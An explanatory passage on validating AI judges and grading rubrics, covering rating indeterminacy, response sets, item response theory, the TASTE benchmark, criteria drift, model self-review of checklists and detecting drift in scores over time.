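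None of these experiments tested reversed criteria on the strongest judges of 2026, so an author who relies on one of those judges should run the test. The office manager could collect 20 old notices and grade them four times, twice with "at most 35 words", once with "no more than 35 words" and once with "more than 35 words". The first three gradings should match, and the fourth should be the opposite. For "a colleague would find this funny", the opposite is "no colleague would find this funny", and a judge that passes the same notice on both criteria is not grading its humour.

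## Checking a rubric against people who disagree

The office manager's four gradings can show whether a judge follows the wording of a criterion, but not whether people would agree that the notices it passes are funny or appropriate. To check that, evaluators usually have people grade some of the same outputs and count how often the judge agrees with them.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle danger, is a typical case. Two experts scored 400 responses separately, then settled their differences to give each response a single pass or fail label. GPT-5 agreed with those labels more often than any other model judge tested.

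### Three premises of the usual check

The check rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Each output has one right label.
2. The raters' majority or consensus finds that label.
3. A judge that matches those labels is measuring the quality named in the rubric.

Assuming that each item has one right label is reasonable in *EmbodiSafety*, where the experts checked things like whether a response identified the source of a danger. The assumption fails for a coffee notice that says "citing burnout". Even after the manager named the audience and defined "appropriate", a careful colleague could either pass or fail the notice. A task with many such items is called an indeterminate rating task.

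A majority vote removes careless slips. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting doesn't help when most raters miss the same thing, as happened with hallucinations that even specialists overlooked. When there is no right label, voting also discards information. A 3–2 split and a 5–0 split produce the same label, so a judge is penalised as much for agreeing with two of the five raters as for agreeing with none.

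Matching the raters is also weaker evidence of validity than it seems. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for visual design, cites the measurement theorist Samuel Messick, who held that validity requires evidence for a specific interpretation of the scores. Agreement with ten office workers is evidence that these colleagues would pass the notice, but not that it is funny. If the judge and the workers both favour long notices, they will agree for a reason unrelated to humour.

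Outputs that are easy to judge inflate the agreement further. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compares two judges only on tasks where they disagree, because the other tasks can't show which judge is closer to human taste. A single overall figure can also hide the criterion that matters most. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two judges matched 82.2% and 81.9% of 320 human labels, but both did worst on the type of label the two human annotators agreed on least.

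Comparing a judge with "human agreement" can also mislead. *EmbodiSafety* calculates agreement between its experts from their first, separate judgments, but compares the judges with the final consensus. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time on yes/no labels and err independently. They agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If their discussion corrects every error, a judge that matches the consensus 85% of the time will look better than the experts, although it is wrong 15% of the time and each expert is wrong only 10% of the time.

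### Forced choices and response sets

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) do not assume that each output has one right label. Most rating tasks use a forced choice, in which the rater must pick a single answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets instead, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Someone torn over "citing burnout" would mark both "yes" and "no".

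Suppose the manager has a batch of borderline notices and asks whether each is appropriate. People find both answers reasonable every time, and so does judge A. When forced to choose, people say "yes" 80% of the time and judge A says it 20% of the time. If their choices are independent, they agree on:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32% of the notices

Judge B sees no possible objection to any of the notices and always says "yes".

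| | Another person | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers found reasonable | Yes and no | Yes and no | Yes only |
| Share of "yes" when forced | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Agreement with one person's forced choice | 68% | 32% | 80% |
| Error against people's response sets | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the usual measure, judge B agrees with people more often than people agree with one another. The gap widens when the judges are compared with the majority of five people, with B agreeing 94% of the time and A 23%.

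The last row uses mean squared error, the measure Guerdan and colleagues recommend. For each possible answer, it takes the share of people who find that answer reasonable, subtracts the judge's share and squares the difference, then adds the squares. Everyone finds "no" reasonable and judge B never does, so B's error is (1 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 1.

The choice of judge matters if the manager wants to hold back any notice that most colleagues could reasonably call inappropriate. Judge B, which did better on the usual check, would post the whole batch. Judge A would hold back every notice, as the colleagues' response sets imply it should.

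### Why people's ratings vary

Guerdan and colleagues separate three things that an ordinary vote mixes together: real differences in how people interpret the task, errors such as lapses of attention, and the effect of having to choose one answer. They connect them in one equation:

forced answers = F × (E × θ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought. E tabulates the probability that a rater mistakenly reports a different set, and F tabulates the probability that a rater chooses each answer from a given set.

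Suppose 100 raters judge one notice. After careful thought, 50 would accept only "yes", 10 only "no", and 40 both. But 10 of those 40 are in a hurry and overlook the case for "no", so 60 raters report only "yes", 10 only "no", and 30 both. When forced to choose, 20 of those 30 say "yes", which makes the final vote 80 to 20. That vote suggests that one rater in five objects to the notice, when half of the raters could see a reasonable objection.

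The vote alone doesn't reveal each person's response set, meaning the answers they would accept. An 80–20 split could mean that 80 people accepted only "yes" and 20 accepted only "no", so two camps disagree. It could also mean that all 100 accepted both answers and 80 chose "yes", so the notice is a borderline case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced answers reveal the response sets only if there is an option for every possible set. A yes/no question needs only a third option, "maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so one extra option isn't enough.

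The equation assumes that all raters make errors with the same probabilities, and that they are all equally likely to choose "pass" when either rating seems right to them. This is doubtful for subjective qualities, since a lenient rater probably chooses "pass" in such cases more often than a strict one. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may violate the assumption.

### How much the choice of measure matters

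In an early version of the paper, five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected with response sets. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, the largest shortfall is 31%. The 31% figure is the one to cite, as a worst case rather than an average.

"Worse" refers to performance on two tasks a judge might do. One is filtering, measured by how often the judge makes the same allow-or-block decision as people. The other is estimating how common a property is, for example what share of a chatbot's replies are toxic.

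Each judge answered every item ten times in each format, which showed how it chose an answer when it was uncertain. When a judge had called a summary "not fluent" under forced choice, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. Two judges with the same uncertainty can therefore give quite different forced answers.

When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also gave the least biased estimates. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure based on forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates were less biased. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

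These experiments have a large gap, because the human datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what people's response sets might look like and repeat the analysis over a range of assumptions, so the size of the effect with real raters is unknown. They also scored the judges on tasks defined by response sets, which favours a measure based on response sets. A manager who only wants to predict how staff would vote should keep the forced choice, but the worked example still holds for one who wants to know which notices people could reasonably object to.

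Their advice is practical and fairly easy to follow. An evaluator should add a defined "maybe" or "tie" where that covers the possibilities, and collect response sets where it doesn't. If thousands of forced ratings already exist, having people answer about 100 items in both formats recovers most of the benefit. If even that is impossible, the evaluator can at least compare the judge's answers with the full split of human votes instead of the majority answer. Response sets take raters more effort, because they have to consider each answer separately.

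### Item response theory

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tries to improve the check in a different way, by testing the judge as a measuring instrument before comparing it with anyone. Exam designers use item response theory to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. When the theory is applied to judges, an output takes the place of the pupil, and each wording of the judge's instructions takes the place of a question. Every output has a hidden quality, θ, and the chance that it scores at least k is:

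P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The threshold β is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α sets how sharply the chance rises with quality. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. An output with a quality of 1 then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a paraphrase of the instructions raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%. In the model, this drop is due to the paraphrase, because the output's quality is still 1.

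A judge has to pass two tests. The spread in quality among outputs with the same score should vary by less than 10% from one wording to another. And at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should come from real differences between outputs, with the rest due to uncertainty in the estimates. Failing one test and passing the other points to different faults, as in these results for news summaries:

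| Judge | Quality rated | Variation between wordings | Reliability | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Relevance | 0.05 | 0.92 | Passes both tests |
| GPT-4o | Coherence | 0.29 | 0.94 | Too sensitive to wording |
| Gemini 2.5 | Consistency | 0.07 | 0.55 | Too imprecise |

Seven judges were tested on four qualities of the summaries, and 9 of the 28 combinations passed. A judge may be fit to grade one quality but not another, so each judge needs a separate test for each quality.

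Only judges that pass are then compared with people. One measure compares how wide a gap in quality the judge and people find between top-scoring and bottom-scoring outputs. Another, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the judge's whole distribution of quality estimates is from the human one. But the two distributions can match even if the judge and the raters disagree about every output. If the distribution is symmetrical, a judge that ranks the summaries in exactly the reverse order could get a distance of 0, so evaluators also need to compare the estimates item by item.

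The method is less suited to humour because, although it allows raters to give different labels, it still assumes that each output's hidden quality, θ, has one true value. Different thresholds can describe a stern rater and a lenient one, but not one person who loves puns and another who prefers deadpan.

Testing consistency first is also a problem for indeterminate tasks. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that model judges' scores varied so much from run to run that some ratings were almost arbitrary. This is usually a fault, but if 80% of people pass a borderline notice, a judge that passes it in 80% of its runs matches their split exactly, even though any two of its runs will agree only 68% of the time. Before rejecting an inconsistent judge, an evaluator should check whether its ratings vary on the same items that people disagree about.

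### TASTE and the items people agree on

Another solution is to leave out the items that divide people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE*, which tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1, for typical model output, to 5, for a proposal that could have come from a full-time safety researcher. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

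People who have just talked to each other will naturally agree more, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. These are the shares of comparisons in which they preferred the same proposal:

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

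Discussion alone didn't bring researchers' preferences closer to those of people outside the conversation. Their agreement with outsiders was clearly better than a coin toss only for preferences they still held with strong confidence afterwards. Only 65 comparisons were of that kind, so the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance.

The benchmark keeps strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and uses no proposal in more than ten pairs, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. They drew one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other pair and checked which was higher, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. Restricting the check to researchers who had scored both gives 83%, but covers only 50 pairs.

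The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest matched about 41%. The margin of error was roughly 10 points either way, so most models' results were indistinguishable from guessing. These models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The 77% figure covers only clear cases. On the unfiltered comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another barely more than half the time. Testing models on clear cases is sensible, since a judge can't show good taste on items where the experts' own preferences are close to random. But the results reveal little about how a judge would handle the excluded items. A humour benchmark built this way would keep only the jokes that nearly everyone loves or hates, so it wouldn't test a judge on the ones people disagree about.

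The models performed poorly partly because of how they applied the rubric. They and the human raters had the same rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' stated justifications were based on that question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though that is only about three more correct answers on 18 pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing.

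The human labels have a weakness too. The researchers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal, six alone and four in discussion. A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from haste.

### Bad wording or different tastes

Many rubric authors take low agreement as a sign that the rubric is bad. In support of this view, the ExPUNations annotators agreed more on the quality that had a full range of graded examples. Others, including Broad in his work on essay marking, hold that competent people value different things, and that a rubric that makes them agree just leaves those things out.

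The recorded discussions in *TASTE* support both. A model sorted the transcripts and attributed 37% of the disagreements to causes that more care or information might remove: someone had misread the proposal, both found its text confusing, someone didn't know the earlier research, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question. Another 44% were substantive. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. The remaining 19% had other causes. So a better rubric could have settled some of the disputes, but probably fewer than half.

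An author can use four tests to find out which explanation fits a criterion. The table shows what to expect if raters split over whether "citing burnout" is appropriate.

| Test | Unclear wording | Borderline case or carelessness | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the wording and rate again | Agreement rises | Little change | Little change |
| Have the same people rate again later | They repeat their verdicts | They contradict themselves | They repeat their verdicts |
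| Compare groups of raters | Groups may read the word differently | No clear pattern | Agreement within groups, not between them |
| Collect response sets | Each person marks one answer | Many mark both in a borderline case | Each person marks one answer |

No single test separates all three columns. Unclear wording and different standards look alike in the second and fourth tests, because a person who has settled on one reading of "appropriate" applies it as consistently as a person with a firm principle. The only way to distinguish unclear wording from different standards is to clarify the word.

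A test of clarified wording needs a control group that rates the notices again with the old wording, since people may agree more just because they are reading the notices a second time. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the rubric is better, since raters could all agree on whether a notice "contains no swear words" without grading what the manager cared about. Han and Kim's clearer clauses had a milder form of this problem.

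Repeat ratings provide a benchmark for agreement between raters. If two people share a standard and differ only through independent slips, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdicts. Suppose raters repeat 90% of their verdicts after a fortnight but agree with one another on only 60%. Slips can't explain most of that gap, so the raters are using different standards or interpretations. If they instead repeat only 65% of their verdicts, more careful grading or a "borderline" option would help more than a debate about taste. The fortnight's gap matters because raters who remember their first verdicts will seem more consistent than they are.

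Comparing groups of raters works best when the author chooses the groups beforehand, such as staff who deal with clients and staff who don't. Anyone who tries twenty ways of dividing the raters will probably find a difference by chance. The obvious grouping may also be the wrong one, as gender mostly was for the HaHackathon jokes. An author can instead group raters by how they graded, as Diederich and colleagues did.

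If the wording is unclear, it needs rewriting, and if cases are borderline, the rubric needs a "maybe". Where standards differ, an author can report each group's verdicts separately or decide whose standard counts. Hamel Husain, whose advice Willison (2024) summarises, recommends deciding whose standard counts from the outset. He prefers one domain expert to many, so that the scores stay consistent, and has the expert answer a single yes/no question and explain each verdict. This suits the lamp shop, where the owner is entitled to decide what counts as a professional reply. But it can't show whether a notice amuses the people who use the kitchen, because they may not share the expert's sense of humour.

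### Judges that disagree about the same text

Model judges also disagree when applying the same document. When the judges in He and colleagues' experiment split over "humanity's benefit" in Anthropic's constitution, the split alone couldn't show whether the phrase was ambiguous, the scenarios were borderline or the judges had different values. The four tests can help here too, and they are easier to run on models than on people because a judge that starts each grading afresh doesn't remember its earlier verdicts.

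Response sets, in which each judge lists every verdict it considers reasonable, would be especially informative. Suppose one judge passes a reply and another fails it, but each accepts the other's verdict as reasonable. They differ only in how they resolve doubt, so the document needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as referring them to a person. If each judge accepts only its own verdict, the developer can ask both which sentence in the document they relied on. If they cite the same sentence, they are reading it differently, and a definition might settle the matter. If they cite different sentences, two of the document's principles conflict, and the developer has to decide which takes priority.

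## Why criteria change during grading, and how to revise them

A developer may not notice that two principles conflict until a judge grades a reply that satisfies one and breaks the other. A person may likewise not notice a problem with a single criterion until they apply it. The office manager could ask for a funny notice, read one in which a toaster mourns the dead coffee machine, and only then realise that jokes about death are unwelcome. This change in what graders want as they grade outputs is called criteria drift, and it is a problem for anyone who needs a fixed standard.

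### Criteria drift in the EvalGen study

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, their tool for writing automatic checks. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that the developer wants to test and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short program or as an instruction to a judge.
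3. While it does so, the developer marks outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that best fits those marks. It then reports the share of bad outputs the checks catch and the share of good ones they wrongly fail.

The nine participants had all built products with language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks.

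Five participants changed their criteria, adding new ones when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting ones they already had. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted most, rather than all, of the items to be proper nouns.

The rule about hashtags also had two readings. If a tweet said "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which searched for the "#" character, so it matched only the second participant's marks. A third participant, who had noticed the same problem, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

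Drift also makes the marks less reliable. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier marks. Those two fails reflected a standard the participant no longer held, and EvalGen was selecting checks to match them.

Shankar and colleagues observe that people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find their criteria. They conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria beforehand. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because the criteria changed in response to the model's outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce different ones. They compare this with courts, where new cases test the law, and with teachers, who update a marking scheme and regrade once they have seen the common mistakes.

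The study clearly shows that people miss things on the first attempt, but it doesn't prove that this is unavoidable. The hashtag rule was underspecified, and whoever wrote it could have fixed it in advance by imagining two tweets. Most participants were also working on somebody else's task, about which they may have had no settled views. Still, nobody can imagine every way a model might fail at an open-ended task such as writing jokes, so it is plausible that people will inevitably miss things there.

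Reading outputs one by one may not be enough if the rubric has a scale. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a later scoring tool called Attune, argues that the rubric's author also has to compare groups of outputs, to find what those with the same score share and how they differ from the rest. For the coffee notice, that would mean comparing the 2s with the 3s before writing an anchor for either score.

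### Discovery or overfitting

The two participants who loosened "all proper nouns" to "most" may have come to understand the task better, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise the second possibility as an objection to criteria drift in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They compare the drift to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

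In one study, five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used nutrition or mathematics teaching services, and five language models wrote criteria for chatbot replies in one of those two fields (the models covered both). Everyone wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three replies. Before reading the replies, the dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or ease of understanding. Afterwards they added an average of 1.4 criteria on layout and 4.2 on ease of understanding.

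The three groups' criteria also became more alike, often because the criteria described something in the replies. For example, one reply opened by explaining why a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that a reply should say right away whether a product is ideal. The language models did this most. People added criteria about errors and gaps, while the models mostly turned what a reply already contained into requirements, which could make its mistakes part of the standard. After reading the replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

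Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of this was genuine drift. Everyone in a field read the same three replies, so their criteria could have converged because reading outputs helped them discover what they wanted, or because they overfitted to those replies. A better test would split the graders at random and show each half replies from a different model. If graders are discovering what they want, the two halves should add similar criteria, or at least accept each other's additions. If they are overfitting, their criteria should differ by model.

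An author without enough graders for that can test the old and new criteria on fresh outputs from another model, labelled by someone who hasn't seen the first batch. If the change reflects a real discovery, the new criteria should agree better with those labels too. It also helps to ask why the grader wants a new criterion. One dietitian banned paleo diets after a reply recommended one. The reply probably just reminded her of the rule, since a dietitian could defend it without having seen the reply. It is harder to justify accepting "most" proper nouns without referring to the outputs.

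A team that monitors a single chatbot needs criteria fitted to that chatbot's flaws. Those criteria become a problem when the team uses them to compare the chatbot with a second one, whose typical faults nobody has looked for.

Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria before they see any outputs, so that the outputs don't sway them. In the EvalGen study, however, the two participants who graded first were glad they had, and one who hadn't said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples. An author can combine the two approaches by saving a draft of the criteria before reading outputs. Neither study tested whether one order leads to more valid scores.

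### Models that apply their own criteria

Because people's criteria change during grading, one alternative is to have a model write the rubric, since it may apply its own wording more reliably. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a method called GER-Eval. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, typically wrote five to eight criteria each for chatbot replies, casual dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model then graded outputs with its own criteria twice, once with graded examples in the prompt and once without.

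The two sets of scores agreed on 41% to 92% of ratings, depending on the model and the material. Averaged over all models and materials, agreement was 69% with the models' own criteria and 71% with human ones. These figures don't support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than those written by people.

Siro and colleagues also had all five models grade with criteria that one of the models had written. With Llama's criteria for dialogue, agreement across the models (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 to 0.81. With GPT-4o's, it ranged from 0.78 for "depth" to 0.49 for "humor" and 0.39 for "creativity". For biomedical summaries, alpha never rose above 0.19 with either model's criteria and was often around zero. Siro and colleagues say that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". But the models also did badly on these summaries with human criteria,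 when their scores correlated with people's at 0.30 at most, so the low agreement may be due as much to the material as to the dialects.

### What self-review does to a checklist

Many developers ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities, often several times in a row. Asgari and colleagues tested this on their security reports, 36 correct and 72 flawed. Twelve of the flawed reports omitted a real risk that whoever wrote the checks by hand hadn't planned for.

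One of the two starting checklists was written by hand. A model drafted the other, and Opus revised it after seeing 36 labelled reports. Based on those reports, Opus added an open question about whether the report mentions every other weakness in the accounts. A model then reviewed each checklist for four rounds without seeing any labels.

| Reviewer | Hand-written checklist: correct reports passed | Label-taught checklist: unplanned omissions caught |
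|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, number of checks fixed | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, may only delete or merge | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written checklist became too strict because the reviewers kept adding requirements. For one company's storage accounts, Opus ended up requiring the report to recommend closing the public folder and to mention both a logging gap on a second account and missing locks or backup settings. All three correct reports and every flawed report failed each of these checks, so the checks no longer separated good reports from bad.

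The label-taught checklist became too lenient about omissions because the reviewers removed or narrowed its open question. That question had caught unforeseen risks because it didn't list what to look for. Opus deleted the question, describing it in one note as "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced it with a list of expected items, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into it.

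Having the model test its own work didn't help. In a separate attempt to repair its original draft, the model wrote 72 test reports and stated which ones should pass. The judge's verdicts matched the model's on 71 or 72 of them in every round, yet the checklist still passed only 6% of the real correct reports. The model had written its "good" reports to its own standard, which included giving advice. A single revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for real correct reports to more than 80%.

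### Credit and blame

To see what the reviewers had removed, Asgari and colleagues needed to know how useful each check was. Counting the outputs a check fails is misleading, because several checks may fail the same output. For checklists where an output must pass every check, they divide each failed output equally among the checks that failed it. Each share counts as credit if the output was bad and as blame if it was good.

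Suppose the lamp shop grades five replies to Priya with four checks: the reply is courteous, is specific to her problem, takes charge, and contains the word "sorry".

| Reply | Owner's label | Checks failed | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's reply with the insult to the warehouse | Bad | Courteous | 1 credit |
| The template | Bad | Specific, takes charge, "sorry" | 1/3 credit each |
| "What a shame about the shade!" | Bad | Takes charge, "sorry" | 1/2 credit each |
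| "Your new shade is in the post and arrives on Friday." | Good | "Sorry" | 1 blame |
| Sam's original reply | Good | None | None |

"Courteous" gets a credit of 1, "specific" gets 0.33, and "takes charge" and "sorry" get 0.83 each. The credits add up to 3, the number of bad replies caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of good replies wrongly failed.

The equal shares come from the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a result among the players who produced it. If we add the four checks to an empty checklist in random order, the template fails as soon as we add one of the three checks it doesn't pass. Each of those three is equally likely to come before the other two, so each gets a third.

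In this example the shop should delete "sorry", because every bad reply would still fail and the good one would pass. It can't delete "courteous", because no other check catches the insult. "Takes charge" seems unnecessary while "sorry" is there, but after "sorry" is deleted, "takes charge" is the only check that catches "What a shame about the shade!" The shop therefore has to recalculate after every change.

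Across all twelve runs of self-review, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct one. The second number is low partly because the starting checklists rarely failed correct reports, so they contained few such checks to delete. New or merged checks often caught the same flawed reports as the 78 deleted checks, so not every deletion let one through. The flaws that the label-taught checklists stopped catching were unplanned omissions, which one open question had been responsible for catching.

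### Acceptance tests for a revision

Asgari and colleagues then asked whether a test could stop harmful revisions. They applied four tests to the ten runs in which the reviewer could do more than delete or merge.

| Test | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Accept a revision only if, on 36 labelled reports, it loses fewer than two correct passes, fewer than two catches and no unplanned omission | It accepted one revision that changed no verdict on those reports but cut the correct reports passed elsewhere from 96% to 71% |
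| Protection by origin | Never delete or rewrite a check that came from a person or from labels, and reject new checks that fail more than half of all reports | New checks that wrongly failed fewer reports still got in |
| Credit test | Keep any check with a catch of its own, and reject new checks with any blame and rewrites that lose such a catch or add a wrong failure | It let reviewers remove the open question, so the checklist caught only 25% to 50% of unplanned omissions |
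| Credit test plus protection | Apply both sets of rules | It failed in one run of the ten |

The credit test dropped the open question because each set of accounts had only one labelled report with an unplanned omission. The researchers hid each report's label when scoring it, so no evidence remained that the question did anything. A check can get zero credit because it is useless or because nobody has labelled an example of the fault it is meant to catch.

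The combined test kept nine of the ten runs within 5 points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet rewrote the open question so thoroughly that the program comparing old and new checks classified it as a new check. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%.

This is a good result for safety, but the much simpler regression test also protected nine of the ten runs, by rejecting every revision in them. Both tests succeeded mainly by preventing change, which was right here because the revisions were harmful. This doesn't show that either test would accept a helpful revision. One case on RAGTruth, the collection of human-labelled replies, is encouraging. Used alone on revisions that kept the number of checks fixed, the credit test raised the share of faithful replies passed from 71% to 86% and the share of unfaithful replies caught from 89% to 93%. But on SummEdits,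 the collection of conversation summaries, the combined test saved only about half of the good summaries that self-review would have lost.

Small teams can apply the credit test without calculating fractions. They only need to know whether a check catches at least one bad output that all the other checks miss, and whether it fails any good output.

### A procedure for revising a rubric

These findings suggest the following routine, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

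1. Write a draft before reading any outputs, and save it. Then grade at least 20 outputs from more than one model, with a reason for each failure. When a criterion changes, regrade the earlier outputs.
2. Divide the labelled outputs into two sets. Use one to find faults in the rubric, and keep the other away from whoever edits it, whether a person or a model. Each set needs plenty of good outputs and at least two examples of every rare fault.
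3. Change one criterion at a time and grade the second set before and after. If three changes go in together and fewer good outputs pass, nobody knows which one to undo.
4. Report the share of good outputs that pass and the share of bad ones that fail. Run the old version twice as well, to see how much of the difference is noise.
5. Require a person's approval for anything a model adds or tightens. Test deletions and merges too, since on SummEdits even these lowered the share of good summaries passed from 78% to 71%.
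6. Save each version with its date, its judge, its aggregation rule, the reason for the change and the origin of every check.
7. Grade old outputs again before comparing them with new ones.

Criteria drift complicates the second step, because an acceptance test assumes that the labels still match what people want. Suppose the office manager now rules out jokes about death, but the notice about the grieving toaster still has last month's label of "good". A correctly revised rubric will fail the notice, and the test will count that as an error. The manager therefore has to relabel the outputs before running the test, without seeing the new rubric's grades. Reconsidering only the labels that differ from those grades will raise the rubric's agreement with the labels, whether or not the rubric is better.

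The second set also becomes less useful with reuse. An author who accepts or rejects twenty changes based on the same fifty outputs will gradually fit the rubric to those fifty, and so should replace some of them with new ones.

### Comparing scores over time

When a rubric changes, a difference between two scores may come from the outputs, the rubric or both. Suppose the lamp shop reported that 70% of replies passed in January and 60% in June, after it had changed both its chatbot and its rubric. It kept the January replies, so it can grade both batches with both rubrics:

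| | January's replies | June's replies |
|---|---|---|
| January's rubric | 70% | 74% |
| June's rubric | 50% | 60% |

The new chatbot is better by either standard, and the apparent decline came from a stricter rubric. If the rows had ranked the chatbots differently, the answer would have depended on which standard the shop now holds. The comparison may still be unfair to the new chatbot if the author wrote June's extra checks while reading only its mistakes. Reading some January replies before editing the rubric reduces that risk.

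The judge can change too, sometimes without notice, when the company that runs it releases an update. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge or its instructions. In Li's tests, replacing one Gemini model with another moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the same model to be stricter lowered them by up to 0.15 for chatbot replies and 0.23 for summaries.

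Small shifts take a lot of re-grading to detect. With 200 labelled replies and one re-graded for every five new outputs, Li's method detected the change of model in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 labelled replies and one re-graded for every twenty new outputs, it detected the change in only 4. A simpler method that ran a standard significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

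Li's method treats the human labels as fixed, but people's scores also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Without the researchers' knowledge, one human-written idea appeared in both rounds. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 out of 1, and its average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale. Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first ratings, and its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than its old ones. The repeated idea's score rose by more than that, so the AI system's higher scores may reflect a change in the raters rather than better ideas.

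Despite the title, the rise in the repeated idea's score could be chance, since the margin of error runs from −0.12 to 1.01, a range that includes zero. The researchers also gave roughly the same weight to originality, clarity and the other criteria in both rounds, so the study is better evidence of noisy ratings than of changing standards. The precaution is useful either way. If the lamp shop's owner labels a new batch in June, it should include a few of January's replies without their old labels. If the owner now marks those replies differently, the labels need dates and version numbers, just as the rubric does.
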